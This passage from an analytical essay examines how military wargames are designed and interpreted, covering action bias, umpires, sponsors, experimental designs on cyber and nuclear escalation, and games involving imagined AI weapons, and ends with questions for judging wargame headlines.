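People who spend a day playing a wargame expect something to happen. League and Dawson write in War on the Rocks that games give players a strong, unrealistic bias towards action. Designers add to this bias by starting the game at a moment of crisis and giving players a list of possible moves. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios when no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and examines whether scenarios leave out the political difficulty of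 using one.

Players' bias towards action has limits. In Schneider's cyber series, no team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 percent did in the second, even though the enemy had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Players who merely wanted excitement would presumably have used them more often.

A deeper objection, from Tecott, is that nobody in the room will die. Players may decide quite differently from leaders who expect to lose cities. Supporters of wargames answer that players become absorbed in the story. Schelling, who took part in American crisis games in the 1960s, recalled that players came to see a game as real or as something that could be real. When Schneider and colleagues asked about details of their scenario, 97.5 percent of people who played an online version of the game answered correctly, compared with 73 percent of people who took a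 matching survey. The players were clearly paying more attention, but this doesn't show that they felt the fear a real leader would. It is also unclear how fear would affect a real leader's decisions, since it could make one leader more cautious and another more likely to strike first.

### Scripts and umpires

Inkstick's *It's time to rethink our wargames* describes *Urban Outbreak 2019*, a US Naval War College game in which players showed physical discomfort and argued about parts of the scenario. The article treats such resistance as useful information, because a plot that makes no sense to players may also confuse commanders. An organiser can record the objections and check whether the result depends on the disputed parts of the scenario.

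Umpires can also influence the result. Tecott points out that they often work quickly and out of sight, and may push a game towards what they want to teach or study. The best-known case of organisers overriding a result is Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American exercise that combined live forces with simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side and used missiles and swarms of small boats to sink much of the American fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. They argued that thousands of troops had come to train and could not go home after the first attack. Restarting the exercise for that reason was fair, but the rest of it could no longer show that the American plan worked.

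Written rules, such as those CSIS used for combat, avoid much of this, but they turn the designers' opinions into numbers. Readers therefore need to see the rules and know which ones changed the outcome. Tecott suggests using more careful combat models to decide what happens between moves, and using games to improve what those models assume about human decisions. Better combat models would make the losses in a Taiwan game more believable, but they would not show how an angry government would respond to those losses.

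### Sponsors and secrecy

Sponsors pay for much American military wargaming. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that since the 2000s organisations such as the navy have sponsored most games at the Naval War College, and that the reports are written for the sponsor. These reports tend to leave out embarrassing remarks. In the 1960s stenographers often recorded what players said, but later archives mostly contain polished summaries. Reddie (2024), a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, lists sponsorship bias among the faults of wargaming, and adds that note-taking is often an afterthought and that many designers treat their games as intellectual property.

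Some sponsors use wargames to persuade people. In April 2023 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the US House of Representatives' committee on China, had its members play a wargame about a war over Taiwan. Schneider describes Gallagher's use of games as partly a way to motivate spending. Games suit that purpose because people remember their lessons better than those of a briefing. *Proud Prophet*, an American wargame of 1983, ended in a nuclear exchange and the message "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, it helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. That change was probably wise, but a vivid ending does not make a game's outcome more likely in a real war.

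Officials can also ignore results they dislike, as they did with the Sigma games on Vietnam. In the Hoover Institution's *Games people play*, Schneider says that the first game of 1964 displeased even supporters of gradual escalation, President Johnson's preferred policy, and that a second game in September produced a very similar result.

Secrecy lets officials speak frankly and use real war plans, but it also means outsiders learn only what someone chooses to release. The Hoover Institution's public archive helps by holding declassified government games as well as academic ones. It can't include what nobody wrote down, however, and the games that governments release may not be typical.

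### Turning a game into an experiment

In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Andrew Reddie and colleagues proposed that researchers combine games with experimental methods and digital tools to collect enough data for statistics. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider later gave guidance on designing such games and on the compromises involved. The main tool is the treatment, a detail that researchers vary between groups of players. In one experiment described in *War on the Rocks*, all the players learned that an enemy had shot down an aircraft, but some heard that it had a crew and others that it was a drone. Players escalated less when it was a drone, which fits RAND's finding that the first human deaths changed the course of its game.

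Schneider and her colleagues used this approach in their cyber series, the International Crisis Wargame, which they ran with 115 teams in places including Norway, Thailand, Argentina and several American universities. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". A neighbour of equal strength, "Other State", stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes over the region. In the second scenario, Other State invades and readies its nuclear forces. The teams wrote a plan, chose from 16 kinds of action and answered surveys about their reasons.

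Nobody played Other State and no umpire decided what happened next, so every team faced the same events. The researchers decided at random whether one side, both or neither had a cyber weapon that could stop the other from launching nuclear weapons. These are the results for all four combinations:

| Who had the cyber weapon | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
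|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the enemy | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

This pattern is why Schneider and colleagues consider overconfidence a greater danger than fear.

The figures on nuclear use are strong evidence for this. The percentages imply that about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference and half the teams had it, the chance that all nine would have it is about 1 in 500 (0.5⁹). The figures on nuclear alerts are much weaker evidence. About 40 percent of teams with the weapon and 28 percent of those without it went on alert, and with 115 teams a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

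The researchers also made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be. They reasoned that if even this weapon had no effect, a weaker one would hardly matter. Since it did have an effect, the result is a worst case, and a more realistic weapon might change behaviour less.

Such experiments are still uncommon. League and Dawson say that most of the games labelled analytic that they have reviewed did not properly measure statistical significance, account for bias or include enough games for comparison.

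### What control takes away

Critics of this approach object that wargames are worth playing because they have an opponent, and these games leave the opponent out. In a real crisis, each side reacts to the other, misreads it and sometimes does something nobody had considered. Van Riper's attack could not have happened in the International Crisis Wargame, because no one played the opposing side.

Schneider and colleagues partly answer this by noting that many teams wrote plans that depended on what Other State did, and some saved their cyber weapon for later. So the players were thinking ahead. But a crisis often becomes dangerous when expectations prove wrong, and that never happened in the game.

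Researchers can have players face live opponents if they simplify the game's world. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used an online game called SIGNAL, in which three players compete for territory and resources on an invented map. Fixed rules decide every result. Players made and broke alliances, and some asked for promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The two nuclear powers had only high-yield nuclear weapons in 209 of the 425 games, and also had low-yield and electromagnetic pulse weapons in the other 216.

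Reddie and Goldblum also put similar situations to people in a survey. In both the survey and the game, people used smaller nuclear weapons in place of larger ones. The extra weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but this trend was weaker in the game, which suggests that surveys can exaggerate how a weapon changes behaviour once an opponent can respond. But SIGNAL's players came from a university laboratory, an online job site and other convenient sources, and they competed for points with towns, oil and iron, so the game is weak evidence of how officials would act over Taiwan.

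Free play and experiments therefore work best in sequence. A free game with a resourceful opponent can reveal an unforeseen danger, and an experiment can then test whether it recurs and what causes it. The Hoover game on AI served mainly as an experiment and did little to reveal new dangers, because its designers had already decided what would go wrong.

### Have wargames come true?

The most famous success comes from the US Naval War College, where officers repeatedly played out wars in the Pacific between the world wars, varying the players, weapons and enemy intentions. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet against Japan, later said that nothing in the war had surprised the navy except the kamikaze attacks. The games may well have prepared officers for much of what happened. But two decades of games would have included many wars that never took place, and Nimitz made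 his remark after he knew how the real war had unfolded. It is better evidence that games help commanders imagine more possibilities than that games predict events.

Wargame designers have to guess at public will and the professionalism of soldiers. For this reason, Schneider doubts that any game predicted how badly Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would go. She also suspects that American games before the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan failed to predict the insurgencies that followed, although few of those games are public. Games about Taiwan have the same weakness, since CSIS's results depend on its assumption that the island would resist.

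A proper test of how well wargames predict events would compare many games with what later happened and count the wrong predictions as well as the right ones. Schneider and colleagues say there is very little research even on what makes some wargames better than others. Until there is more, wargames' record of success mostly reflects which games people remember.

### China's own wargames

Little is publicly known about how China wargames a war over Taiwan. Chinese officers and students play wargames, and in 2017 an AI program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human players at a national contest. Some Chinese training is also difficult for the troops being trained. In 2014 exercises at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, the unit that played the enemy beat six of the seven visiting brigades. Those were field exercises on land, so they don't show whether officers can tell Xi that an invasion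 would fail.

An American wargame in which the invasion of Taiwan fails can't deter Beijing if the invasion succeeds in China's own games. The PLA's games could plausibly leave out American and Japanese intervention, as BladeAI's commercial simulation did, or rely on the inflated readiness reports that Lim warns about. Either fault would make an operation look safer than it is. No public evidence shows how common either fault is in the PLA's games.

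### When the weapon is imaginary

Players in games about AI have to judge a machine that does not exist. In the Hoover game, teams read how accurate the weapon was but could not test it. Players do not necessarily believe what they read about a new technology. In the International Crisis Wargame, just over 30 percent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway. Some teams facing the enemy's cyber weapon planned to repair the weakness it exploited, although they had read that it was unclear how.

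Players in the Hoover game may also have replaced the stated accuracy figure with their own idea of how well AI works. That could explain why accuracy had no detectable effect, since teams with the better system and teams with the worse one would have held similar beliefs about how accurate it was. Designers could check this by asking players afterwards how often they thought the weapon would be wrong. They could also let players use a simulated version before the crisis and see its mistakes.

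Few players know how such systems fail. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know what is to be done* (2019) argues that the newer an idea is, the fewer real experts there are to play it, and that many non-experts wrongly think they are experts. A game with experts explores a new weapon's best use and its weaknesses, while a game with non-experts shows how badly people may use it and what training they need. For AI, the game with non-experts may be more realistic, since the officials who would authorise such a weapon are unlikely to be engineers. Schneider told The Record that the Pentagon's policy staff understand the limits of AI better than the people who will operate it. But a game designer who doesn't know how the system would fail has to invent a failure or, as in the Hoover game, leave it unexplained.

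The technology also changes faster than researchers can run a long series of games. The Hoover series began nine months after ChatGPT appeared, so players' distrust of the weapon may reflect what they knew of AI then. People who have since used better systems at work might trust it more, or have seen enough errors to trust it less. Classified systems are even harder to represent in a public game, because the designers may not know what those systems can do. Results that depend less on the technology should stay valid longer, such as the finding that China's reaction to the accident affected what the teams did next.

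### Questions to ask about a headline

A newspaper could truthfully report that an AI weapon killed people by mistake in every session of the Hoover game, without mentioning that the organisers had scripted the accident. A few questions would catch this and most similar omissions:

1. What had the organisers already decided before the players made a choice?
2. How many times did they run the game, and with how many separate teams?
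3. Who played the other side, and could they do something unexpected?
4. Could the players wait, apologise or back down, and would the rules have punished them for it?
5. Is there a comparison group, for example teams with a human operator instead of an AI system?
6. Who paid for the game, and can outsiders read its rules and data?
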